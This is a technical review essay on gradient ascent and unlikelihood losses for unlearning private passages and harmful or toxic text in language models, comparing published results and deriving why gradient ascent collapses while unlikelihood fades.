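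Markers like those in conditional training can themselves be masked, so that the model reads them without learning to predict them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared versions of a 120-billion-parameter model trained with and without this masking on text containing an invented marker word. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the version that had only read the marker was markedly safer, for reasons that remain poorly understood.

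Another approach is to train the model to continue unsafe text safely. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) keep the unsafe beginning of a document but have an existing, stronger model rewrite the next 128 tokens safely. The stronger model also judges the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts, and training favours the best of them. This resembles the baked-in safety of Xu and colleagues, and the team includes Ilia Kulikov and Jason Weston, who had worked on the original unlikelihood loss. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, continued pretraining with this method improved safety by 18.5 percent relative to standard pretraining, and training from scratch improved it by 14.4 percent. The method needs much more computation than masking or a penalty, because the stronger model has to rewrite and judge text throughout training.

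## How did gradient ascent become an unlearning method, and what does it do to toxic text?

Privacy law led to the use of gradient ascent for unlearning in language models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their data to be deleted, but models may have already learned from it. Cao and Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015 as an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. For several years, most of the research was on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes.

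### Reversed gradients in image classifiers

In November 2019, eight months after He and Glass's first paper on negative training, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto tested a method they called "negative gradient" in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. It trains an image classifier to increase its loss on the forget set, the images it is meant to forget. They used it as one of four simple baselines to compare with their own methods, which add noise to the network's weights to destroy information about those images.

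The usual argument for gradient ascent is that training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising it again should roughly undo that training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe this as "reverting" the earlier optimisation. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that gradient ascent isn't a true inverse of training, because the result of training depends on the path it took. For example, a training step on one photograph changes the starting weights for every later step. A reversed step at the end starts from the final weights, so it doesn't retrace the path or remove the photograph's effect on later steps.

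### Forgetting memorised passages

Jang, Yoon and colleagues brought the method to large language models in October 2022 with *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They were motivated partly by the case of Iruda, a Korean chatbot that gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers and became the subject of a lawsuit in 2021. They wanted a way to remove particular passages from a trained model with a few updates.

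Their method is gradient ascent on the passage. He and Glass had applied the same update to malicious replies, but they also included a positive term. Without that term, the results depend heavily on when training stops.

Jang and colleagues stop when the model knows the passage no better than text it has never seen. They use two measures:

- Extraction likelihood tests whether someone could get the passage out of the model. The model receives the beginning of the passage and continues it by greedy decoding. The score is the share of ten-token sequences in the continuation that also occur in the real remainder, averaged over beginnings of every length.
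- Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage that the model ranks first, given the real text before them.

They computed both scores on 10,000 unseen passages. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores averaged 5.7 and 33.3 percent, and unlearning ended once both scores on the forget set had fallen below these averages. He and Glass had chosen their threshold in a similar way.

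The rule only approximates what retraining would achieve. Its target is an average over all kinds of text, so it is the same for a software licence and a private letter. A retrained model might still predict a standard licence very well, because licences resemble one another. Jang and colleagues also applied the rule to the average of a batch of passages, so a few passages could remain easier to extract than the threshold allows. They acknowledge that real attacks may be more complicated than giving the model the start of a passage.

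### Little forgotten, much disturbed

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Jang and colleagues made five random draws of 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, from training text known to be fairly easy to extract. The table gives averages before and after unlearning. The accuracy column covers nine tests of language, common sense and science, and the dialogue column gives the average F1 on four conversation datasets.

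| Parameters | Extraction likelihood | Accuracy | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 38.3 → 1,986 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 18.6 → 26.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 16.2 → 21.1 |

Forgetting worked at every model size, and for the 1.3-billion-parameter model it took about 3.5 million times less computation than pretraining a comparable model. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models lose little or no general ability. The accuracy column supports this, but the last column shows that perplexity rose by 44 percent in the middle model and 31 percent in the largest, with a forget set of only 6,400 tokens. When He and Glass trained against malicious replies, using a positive term and much smaller models, perplexity rose by at most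 10 percent.

Jang and colleagues report perplexity in an appendix but argue that it may be the wrong measure here. They think gradient ascent flattens the probabilities, so the top token becomes less likely but usually still ranks first. Most of their accuracy tests only require the model to rank a few options correctly, which would explain why the scores hold up. Flatter probabilities would do more harm when text is sampled from the model. Dialogue scores fell even for the larger models.

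Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on which passages the model had to forget. Before unlearning, the smallest model predicted the last word of a passage with 37.6 percent accuracy. After unlearning, it scored 42.3, 17.1, 45.6, 2.6 and 44.5 percent in five runs that differed only in which 32 passages it had to forget. Jang and colleagues emphasize the gains, which were as large as ten percentage points on this test for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but a developer who has to honour a deletion request can't choose the passage.

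The type of text mattered too. In a test with ten passes over eight passages, forgetting corporate emails lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting the background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. Jang and colleagues suggest that forgetting lists and code does less harm than forgetting plain English prose. This fits the later finding that penalising toxic Reddit posts harms the model most on harmless Reddit posts, since prose shares more of its wording with the other text the model writes. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of all sizes, but forgetting the same passages in four groups of 32 barely lowered average accuracy. The later groups needed only one or two passes, perhaps because the passages resembled one another.

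The printed samples show what a model writes in place of a forgotten passage. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed a page of publishers' addresses almost perfectly. Afterwards it reproduced about 3 percent of it and wrote text such as "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." Given the start of an artist's blog, the unlearned model repeated over and over that it had been working on a project "for a while now". Welleck and colleagues designed the unlikelihood loss to prevent this kind of repetition.

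### Harmful replies

A year later, in October 2023, Yao, Xu and Liu turned the method from private data to harmful behaviour. Yao and colleagues took questions such as how to hurt people, paired them with harmful answers, and treated the pairs as a forget set even though the model might never have trained on them. Each update combines three losses:

total loss = ε₁ × forget loss + ε₂ × mismatch loss + ε₃ × normal loss

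The forget loss applies gradient ascent only to the tokens of the harmful answer, because including the question worked much less well. The mismatch loss is ordinary likelihood training on the harmful question paired with an unrelated answer from the normal data. The normal loss grows as the model's probabilities on harmless questions and answers differ more from those of the original model.

Yao and colleagues favor negative examples partly because of cost and partly because they target unwanted output more directly. Suppose a model gives high probability to the name of a weapon as the first word of its answer. Training on good answers lowers that probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of other words, whereas gradient ascent lowers it directly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers consider the method coarse, but argue that a large language model has enough capacity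 to tolerate it.

Their first trials used gradient ascent alone on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60. If that is an average per token, the model gave each token of those answers a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. Yet it still answered harmful questions with insults. It was giving different harmful answers from the ones it had been trained against. Bae and colleagues' chatbot had similarly changed little in live conversation, despite a huge rise in perplexity on the unwanted replies. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was producing blanks or nonsense, even for ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer" with no answer after it.

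The main experiments therefore add the normal loss. The row that Yao and colleagues label "GA", for gradient ascent, combines gradient ascent with the normal loss and omits only the mismatch loss. The table shows results for the same model on 200 harmful questions it had not trained on. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a reply, and the last column is a reward model's average score for answers to normal questions, where higher is better. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard but more expensive way to train an assistant, using people's judgements of its answers.

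| Training | Harmful replies | Diversity | Fluency | Normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | .804 | 2.72 | -3.60 |
| Likelihood training on books | 34.5% | .584 | 2.75 | -5.26 |
| Gradient ascent and normal loss | 3% | .101 | Not meaningful | -3.84 |
| All three losses | 7% | .818 | 1.56 | -2.98 |
| All three, with a fixed refusal | 3% | .816 | 1.42 | -3.26 |
| RLHF | 7.5% | .876 | 3.50 | -3.21 |

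The figures in the fluency column are probably logarithms. Yao and colleagues define fluency as the perplexity of the replies under the original model, with lower values better, but perplexity can't be less than 1 and they report 0.80 for another model. A low value shows only that the text is predictable. They marked fluency as not meaningful when more than 80 percent of the output was a single repeated character, which happened with gradient ascent and the normal loss.

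That combination reduced harmful replies from 106 in 200 to 6, compared with 15 for RLHF, and took about 2 percent as long to run as RLHF. Yao and colleagues call this better alignment performance, and it is by their standard, which counts nonsense as a success. But because a blank reply can't be harmful, the 3 percent rate of harmful replies doesn't show whether the model could answer a difficult question decently.

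The mismatch loss restored variety to this model's replies. Yao and colleagues think that training on a grammatical answer, even to the wrong question, preserves the model's ability to form sentences. The mismatch loss worked less well on Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, where adding it left 3 percent of replies harmful and diversity at .167, about half the original model's .358. Without the mismatch loss, diversity was .955, but random strings also score highly on that measure, and Yao and colleagues describe the replies in these experiments as mostly blanks or nonsense. The Llama 2 model trained without the mismatch loss scored -4.25 on normal questions, down from -3.34.

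Negative examples alone were enough to stop the harmful replies, but not to keep the model usable. The method that kept it usable also trained on harmless questions and answers at every step. In practice, "only negative examples" means that nobody had to write good answers to the harmful questions. Even that seems to save little work, because replacing the random answers with the single sentence "I can't assist it" worked about as well and gave users a reply they could understand.

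Yao and colleagues also conclude that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour, since the effect carried over to new questions. A simpler explanation, which they offer for a parallel experiment on false answers, is that the model may learn to distinguish two kinds of question and withhold answers to one of them. The harmful questions all came from one dataset and the normal ones from another. Yao and colleagues warn that a model can take this shortcut if the two datasets differ in format. They chose two question-and-answer sets to reduce the risk, but these still differ in topic and style.

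### Gradient ascent on toxic comments

Before that work on harmful answers, a smaller experiment had already tested gradient ascent on plainly toxic text. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it as a baseline for a method of their own. They trained GPT-2 models on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, with the sign of the loss reversed. They then had each model write 1,000 continuations of the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", scored them with Detoxify, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters:

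| Method | Toxic continuations | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Likelihood training on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Likelihood training on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent scores best in the first column, but the resulting model is useless. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about 50,000. After gradient ascent, the perplexity is 10 billion, which is 200,000 times worse. Jang and colleagues attribute their own results to flattened probabilities, but flattening can't produce a perplexity that high, so the model here must have become confident in the wrong tokens.

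A toxicity rate of zero is therefore as meaningless as it would be for 1,000 blank pages. The next column gives an average score of 0.45. If Detoxify's cut-off was the usual 0.5, at least half of the continuations scored between 0.4 and 0.5, since none scored above the cut-off. The same baseline on the two smaller GPT-2 models had an average of 0.00, again with perplexity over 10 billion. Detoxify was trained on comments written by people, and its scores for gibberish probably depend on which gibberish it receives.

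The baseline was also a harsh version of gradient ascent. It had no positive term and, unlike Jang and colleagues' procedure, no rule for stopping early. For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues ran gradient ascent with the same settings as ordinary fine-tuning. They presumably did the same for text, where fine-tuning meant five passes over the comments. Their own method had a strength setting, which they tuned to keep perplexity close to the original model's. The experiment therefore shows the effects of unrestrained gradient ascent, but not how a more careful version would have performed.

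Image experiments by Ilharco and colleagues suggest that the damage from gradient ascent depends heavily on how far the weights move. Gradient ascent cut the accuracy of their largest classifier on the unwanted tasks from 64.8 to 3.9 percent, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 75.5 to 16.3 percent. When they moved the weights only part of the way from the original model towards the one produced by gradient ascent, the classifiers forgot the unwanted tasks and lost even less accuracy on ordinary images than with the researchers' own method. The researchers report no such test for toxic text.

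Zhang and colleagues later named the failure catastrophic collapse, and attributed it to the way gradient ascent continues to update the model after it has stopped predicting the unwanted text. By July 2026, researchers hardly considered plain gradient ascent a serious option. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison of 14 methods as "a degenerate boundary case, not a method", after finding that it reduced the model's general ability to zero and turned its output to noise.

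### Subtracting a toxic model

The method that Ilharco and colleagues proposed reaches a similar goal without a reversed gradient. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments in the ordinary way, which makes it more toxic. The task vector is the difference between the two sets of weights:

task vector = weights of the toxic copy - weights of the original model

Adding this vector to the original would reproduce the toxic copy. Subtracting it moves the model in the opposite direction:

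new weights = original weights - λ × task vector

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in the task vector is 0.06. With λ at 0.5, the new weight is 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that left perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

Ilharco and colleagues train a copy of the model on toxic text with the ordinary likelihood objective, and can stop once the copy predicts that text well. They then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model in one step, whose size the developer chooses. Gradient ascent instead recalculates its direction at every step, from a model that earlier steps have already damaged. The most similar method in earlier dialogue work is DExperts, which subtracts a toxic model's logits while the chatbot writes and not its weights beforehand.

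Subtraction cut GPT-2 Large's toxic continuations from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent after fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the vector's direction must carry information about toxicity. The method did less for smaller models. Toxic continuations fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity rose from 18.5 to 18.9. Ilharco and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement even in the largest model on the most difficult openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*.

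Perplexity on Wikipedia text may also have missed some of the harm. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, found that subtracting a whole toxic task vector lowers a language model's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that trains on toxic comments also learns other things from them, and subtraction removes those too. Damirchi and colleagues compare several task vectors, set aside the part they share, and subtract only the part specific to the toxic one. This reduced toxicity by 47 percent on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and preserved the scores on the general tests.

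### Did the unlearning researchers know the dialogue work?

The update in these unlearning papers is the same as He and Glass's, used for a different purpose, but judging by the papers' reference lists, it does not seem to have come from He and Glass's work. Jang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues cite neither He and Glass's negative training nor the two 2019 papers on unlikelihood. Jang and colleagues do cite Margaret Li, but only as a co-author of a set of conversations that they used for testing.

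Yao and colleagues credit gradient ascent to a 2022 paper by Thudi and others on unlearning in classifiers, while Ilharco and colleagues credit it to Golatkar's group and another paper on classifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite Golatkar, Thudi, Jang and Yao. Later work repeated this history. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) credits Jang and colleagues with the first study of gradient ascent in large language models, which is fair if "large" excludes He and Glass's small recurrent networks.

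Some of the unlearning researchers may have read the earlier papers without citing them, and the two communities did overlap. Ilharco and colleagues thank a Margaret Li for comments, very probably the same researcher, and his coauthor Suchin Gururangan had worked on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Even so, independent discovery is the better explanation, because the unlearning researchers consistently describe where they found the method, and reversing a sign is simple enough for two groups to think of separately.

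One paper, *Quark* (2022), connected the two fields. In it, Lu, Welleck and others described making a language model less toxic as "unlearning", five months before Jang and colleagues' paper. Sean Welleck had led the original work on the unlikelihood loss, and *Quark* uses that loss both as a baseline for reducing repetition and in combination with its own method. That method scores the model's own text, marks each piece by quality, and trains on it by likelihood rather than gradient ascent, much like the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues later applied during pretraining. Ilharco and colleagues cite *Quark* among ways to change a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues mention it in a footnote as work "claiming to do unlearning", and set it aside because it needs positive examples.

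## Why does gradient ascent run away when unlikelihood settles?

Plain gradient ascent on toxic comments left GPT-2 with a perplexity above 10 billion. Unlikelihood training raised a chatbot's perplexity by only 26 percent, even with a penalty weight of 1,000. The set-ups differed in many ways, but part of the contrast comes from the losses. For a single unwanted token, both losses move the logits in exactly the same direction, but by different amounts that depend on how probable the token already is.

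### The two gradients

Let p be the probability of the unwanted token and p_j the probability of some other token j. The softmax determines how p responds to a small change in each logit:

- raising the unwanted token's logit changes p at the rate p × (1 - p)
- raising the logit of token j changes p at the rate -p × p_j

Gradient ascent minimises log p, whose derivative with respect to p is 1/p. Multiplying 1/p by the two rates gives the derivatives with respect to the logits, 1 - p for the unwanted token and -p_j for every other token. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the unwanted token's logit by 1 - p and raises every other logit by p_j.

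Unlikelihood minimises -log(1 - p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 - p). Multiplying this by the derivative of p with respect to each logit gives the gradient, so a step lowers the unwanted token's logit by p and raises every other logit by p × p_j / (1 - p).

Each unlikelihood push equals the gradient-ascent push times p / (1 - p):

| Probability of the unwanted token | Gradient ascent lowers its logit by | Unlikelihood lowers its logit by | Unlikelihood push relative to gradient ascent |
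|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | About 1/100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | About 1/10,000 |

Unlikelihood pushes a token's probability down harder than gradient ascent does while that probability is above one half, and its push fades as the probability falls. Gradient ascent pushes hardest when the probability is already close to zero. *CE-U* (2025) criticises gradient ascent for this and proposes another loss, whose gradient is large on confident predictions and small on tokens the model has already forgotten.

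### One step, and then five more

Suppose the model has read "You are" and the unwanted next word is "stupid". The word "xylem" stands for all the words that make no sense there. One step of size 1 on the logits gives:

| Token | Before | After gradient ascent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.382 |
| right | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.421 |
| kind | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
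| xylem | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.062 |

Unlikelihood removes more probability from "stupid" than gradient ascent does because "stupid" starts above one half. Under both losses, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. "Right" was already likely, so it gains more than three quarters of the probability that "stupid" loses, and even "xylem" gains a little.

Now let "stupid" start at 0.01, with the other three words sharing the rest in the same proportions as before:

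| Token | Start | Gradient ascent, 1 step | Gradient ascent, 5 steps | Unlikelihood, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.009 |
| right | 0.619 | 0.714 | 0.981 | 0.624 |
| kind | 0.248 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.245 |
| xylem | 0.124 | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.122 |

The first gradient-ascent step lowers the probability of "stupid" by only 0.008 but raises that of "right" by 0.095. Nearly all of that gain comes from "kind" and "xylem", which nobody wanted to penalise. After five steps of gradient ascent, the model almost always outputs "right", while unlikelihood has hardly changed the probabilities.

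*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this pattern the squeezing effect. It also notes that many gradient-ascent methods just reverse the sign of the learning rate, and so lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the effect to "easy" negative examples, to which the model already assigns low probability.

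Unlikelihood would eventually squeeze the probabilities in the same way. Its pushes are proportional to those of gradient ascent, so with small enough steps the logits would follow the same path at a different speed. Gradient ascent needs three steps to bring the probability of "stupid" from 0.01 to below 0.0001, while unlikelihood needs more than 5,000. In both cases, "right" then has a probability of about 0.9. Unlikelihood settles only in the sense that it slows almost to a halt as its loss approaches zero, which it never quite reaches.

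### Penalties on a word that is sometimes right

A fading push also allows a balance with the positive term. In the earlier example of "are" after "you", where a share q of the cases came from penalised text, unlikelihood left the probability p of "are" at 1 - q. With gradient ascent, the average loss is

-(1 - q) × log p + q × log p = (2q - 1) × log p

This loss has no minimum for p strictly between 0 and 1. If fewer than half of the cases come from penalised text, the positive term dominates and p rises to 1. If more than half do, the loss falls without limit as p approaches 0.

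In Wang and colleagues' Reddit data, 16 percent of the text is definitely toxic, and 54 percent is definitely or possibly toxic. If the loss penalises only the definitely toxic text, unlikelihood gives "are" a probability of 0.84, while gradient ascent takes it to 1. If the loss also penalises the possibly toxic text, unlikelihood gives 0.46, while gradient ascent takes the probability towards zero. Gradient ascent is therefore less harmful for words that seldom occur in penalised text. But a small change in the data or in the weight of the positive term can change the damage to a common word from none to unlimited. The results of He and Glass fit this, since frequent words in their chatbots were damaged most when the positive term had a low weight.

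*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues more generally that an objective with no lower limit does not encourage the model to preserve anything. If the loss can always fall further by making one token less likely, that decrease can outweigh any finite loss on other text.

### How the push reaches other text

The examples above change the logits after a single piece of text. A real training step changes weights that the network uses for every text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for the effect of one small step on text x upon the model's predictions for another text x':

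change in log-probabilities on x' ≈ -η × A × K × G

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained text x. K measures how much the logits on x and x' depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts changes in the logits on x' into changes in log-probabilities.

K is large for texts that resemble each other. This would explain why penalising toxic Reddit posts hurt predictions of harmless Reddit posts but not of the more general text in Dolma. The two losses differ in G, which shrinks along with the probability of the unwanted text under unlikelihood but levels off at nearly its full size under gradient ascent. Every further step of gradient ascent can therefore disrupt predictions on x', even though lowering the probability of x any further has no benefit.

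Small effects on ordinary text add up over many steps. Suppose that 5 percent of the push on an unwanted word carries over to the same word in ordinary text, and that the unwanted word's probability has already fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent then lowers the word's logit in ordinary text by about 0.05 per step, or 10 after 200 steps, which divides its odds by about 22,000. Unlikelihood lowers the logit by at most 0.1 over the same steps, which cuts the odds by no more than a tenth.

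A likelihood term on ordinary text would resist this, but only after some damage has occurred. It raises the logit of a correct token by 1 - p, where p is now that token's probability. This push is close to zero while the model predicts ordinary text well, and it grows enough to hold back a constant push only once those predictions have worsened.

### The collapse that Zhang and colleagues measured

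The best-known analysis of catastrophic collapse, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a simple classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the input's features. The gradient for the unwanted label's weights is (1 - p) times the input, where p is the probability the classifier gives that label. Once the classifier has forgotten the example, p is close to 0 and the gradient nearly equals the input, so each further step moves the weights by about the same amount.

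"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" proves that when a two-label classifier is trained with gradient ascent, the distance from its starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under the paper's own loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof requires the examples in the forget set to be nearly unrelated to one another and no more numerous than the features, so it doesn't directly cover language models.

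They did not analyse unlikelihood, but in the four-word example it behaves like their slower loss. Once p is small, 1/p grows by between one and two per step, so log p falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues first tested a small artificial problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Because retraining such a model is easy, they could measure how far each method was from the retrained model. Gradient ascent came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps, but moved further and further from it on the retain set, even with a positive term. They had chosen learning rates that kept gradient ascent stable over the full 2,000 steps.

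They then used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. They measured forgetting with a statistical test of whether the model's answers could be told apart from those of a retrained model, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

With two authors to unlearn, gradient ascent scored best at the sixth update and then became much worse. With 10 or 20, its score never reached 0.05 before falling. Adding a positive term didn't change this pattern. Gradient ascent alone quickly reduced the model's general ability to zero and turned its answers into gibberish.

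The forgetting score falls because gradient ascent pushes the probability of those answers below what the retrained model gives them. A developer would have to stop training at the right moment, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting that moment.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* also concludes that the push never vanishes under plain gradient ascent, so training "does not converge at all". In an illustrative run on a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, gradient ascent drove the loss on retained text into the hundreds within roughly ten steps. If that loss is an average per token, it is far worse than guessing uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.

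When the same paper added a positive term to gradient ascent, the one-billion-parameter model kept much of its general ability, but the eight-billion-parameter model lost most of it. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports gibberish output even with a positive term.

A loss whose gradient fades doesn't guarantee a usable model either. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven-billion-parameter models trained to forget hazardous biology. The original model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly. After gradient ascent with a positive term, it answered only 53, as did the model trained with Zhang and colleagues' gentler loss. On a Llama 3 model, the same two methods reduced the number from 1,720 to 505 and 519, respectively. Gu and colleagues downloaded at least some of these models ready-made, so poorly chosen settings may be partly to blame, but the results show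 that the shape of the loss isn't the only thing that matters.

### Where the displaced probability goes

When a training step moves each logit separately, as in the four-word example, the most probable alternative gains most. A real network links the logits because it computes them all from the same list of numbers, h, which summarises the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list, W. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step that changes h therefore changes every logit.

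Gradient ascent moves h away from the unwanted token's W and towards the average W of the tokens that the model currently predicts. Once "right" has nearly all the probability, h moves in the direction of W(right) - W(stupid). Suppose the lists have just two entries:

| Token | W | Change in logit when h moves by (0, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| stupid | (1, 1) | -1 |
| right | (1, 0) | 0 |
| xylem | (0.5, -2) | +2 |

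The difference between "right" and "stupid" is (0, -1), and "xylem" happens to lie furthest in that direction. Its logit rises by 2 while the logit of "right" stays the same. Starting from the probabilities after five steps of gradient ascent, "xylem" would overtake "right" on the third additional step. Unlikelihood would push h in the same direction, but h would hardly move because "stupid" has a probability of only 0.000002 by then.

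*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports related shifts in real models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of an accepted and a rejected reply and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The gap can widen even if both log-probabilities fall, as long as that of the rejected reply falls faster.

They trained several models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. Some shifts were harmless. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability mostly moved to other spellings such as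 "yes".

Their explanation relies on the same geometry. "No" and "Never" have similar lists, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. The remainder can point towards unrelated words or even opposites.

Probability can also shift between whole replies in this way. Razin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 assistant on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations prevented this more effectively than adding a likelihood term.

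DPO differs from plain gradient ascent because it also trains on the accepted reply, and its gradient shrinks as the model comes to favor that reply over the rejected one. But both methods lower the log-probability of an unwanted reply without specifying what should replace it. The first trials by Yao and colleagues probably show the same problem, since new harmful answers replaced the old ones.

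Gu and colleagues found that after unlearning with gradient-ascent methods, among which they include the loss of Zhang and colleagues, models gave very high logits to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. This fits the huge perplexity that Ilharco and colleagues measured.

It also produced a misleading sign of success. Many of these models often chose "I don't know" when it was the fifth option in a multiple-choice question, but they had learned to favour that position and were not admitting ignorance. They chose the fifth option about as often when Gu and colleagues changed its text to "I like the weather in California". A Llama 3 model trained with the gentler loss picked it 71 percent of the time in both cases. When the researchers shuffled the options for seven-billion-parameter models, the rate fell to around the 20 percent expected from guessing.

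### What unlikelihood leaves in place

Because the push fades as a word becomes less likely, unlikelihood training is slow to make a rare word rarer. If an unwanted word has a probability of 0.01, one unlikelihood step in the four-word example reduces it only to 0.0099. A developer who needs an insult to be extremely rare would have to train for a very long time or use a larger weight, which would also increase the penalty on likely words.

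*Crossing the Margin Cliff* shows where other losses whose push fades tend to stop. It compares the correct forgotten token with its strongest competitor at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. In a one-billion-parameter model retrained without the forget set, the correct token was typically about 1/55 as probable as its competitor. After the 14 unlearning methods, it was still between about a tenth and nearly nine tenths as probable. The paper didn't test unlikelihood, but unlikelihood meets its definition of a loss whose push vanishes with the token's probability. Some of the 14 methods don't meet that definition and stopped in the same range, so the fading push can't be the only reason methods stop there.

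Unlikelihood has an advantage at the other extreme, when a model has memorised a passage and may give each token a probability of 0.999. Gradient ascent then pushes the token's logit down by 0.001, while unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.999. Klochkov (2025) compares the two losses in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, and argues that gradient ascent has difficulty moving the model out of the memorised state and, once the model has left it, produces "explosive gradients" that can make the model collapse. The push on a logit never exceeds 1, but the gradient on the network's weights can be much larger.

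As a remedy, Klochkov introduces a loss he calls negative log-unlikelihood. Its formula, -log(1 - p), is the one Welleck and colleagues used in 2019. The loss improved some scores on the MUSE unlearning benchmark when combined with an optimisation method that keeps each version of the model close to a slowly changing reference copy. Because the two were used together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loss.

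Unlikelihood can also raise tokens that have nothing to do with the right answer. How far it does so depends on the positive term. Welleck and colleagues give the combined push on each logit when likelihood and unlikelihood act at the same position:

push on token i = (1 if i is the correct token, otherwise 0) - m × p_i

The multiplier m is 1 + α for the unwanted token and 1 - α × p / (1 - p) for every other token, where p is again the probability of the unwanted token. In the first table's example, "You are", with "kind" as the correct word and α at 1, the logit of "stupid" falls by 1.2 and that of "kind" rises by 1.05, while "right" rises by 0.125 and "xylem" by 0.025. If the probability of "stupid" had been below 0.5, the logits of "right" and "xylem" would have fallen, as in ordinary training. Tokens that are neither correct nor unwanted rise when p is above 1 / (1 + α), so a larger α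 makes this more common. At an α of 10, the threshold is 0.09.

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Shaojie Jiang and three colleagues treat it as a basic flaw that the unlikelihood term, taken by itself, always raises the logits of irrelevant tokens. This criticism matters less for Welleck and colleagues' token-level objective, where the positive term acts at the same position and usually outweighs the upward push. It applies more fully to training on toxic replies. The positive examples there are usually other texts, so nothing lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens at each position in the toxic reply.

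A higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability. In the second table, "xylem" loses probability under both losses even though they raise its logit, because the logit of "right" rises more. Irrelevant words gaining probability is therefore mainly a problem while the unwanted word is still likely.

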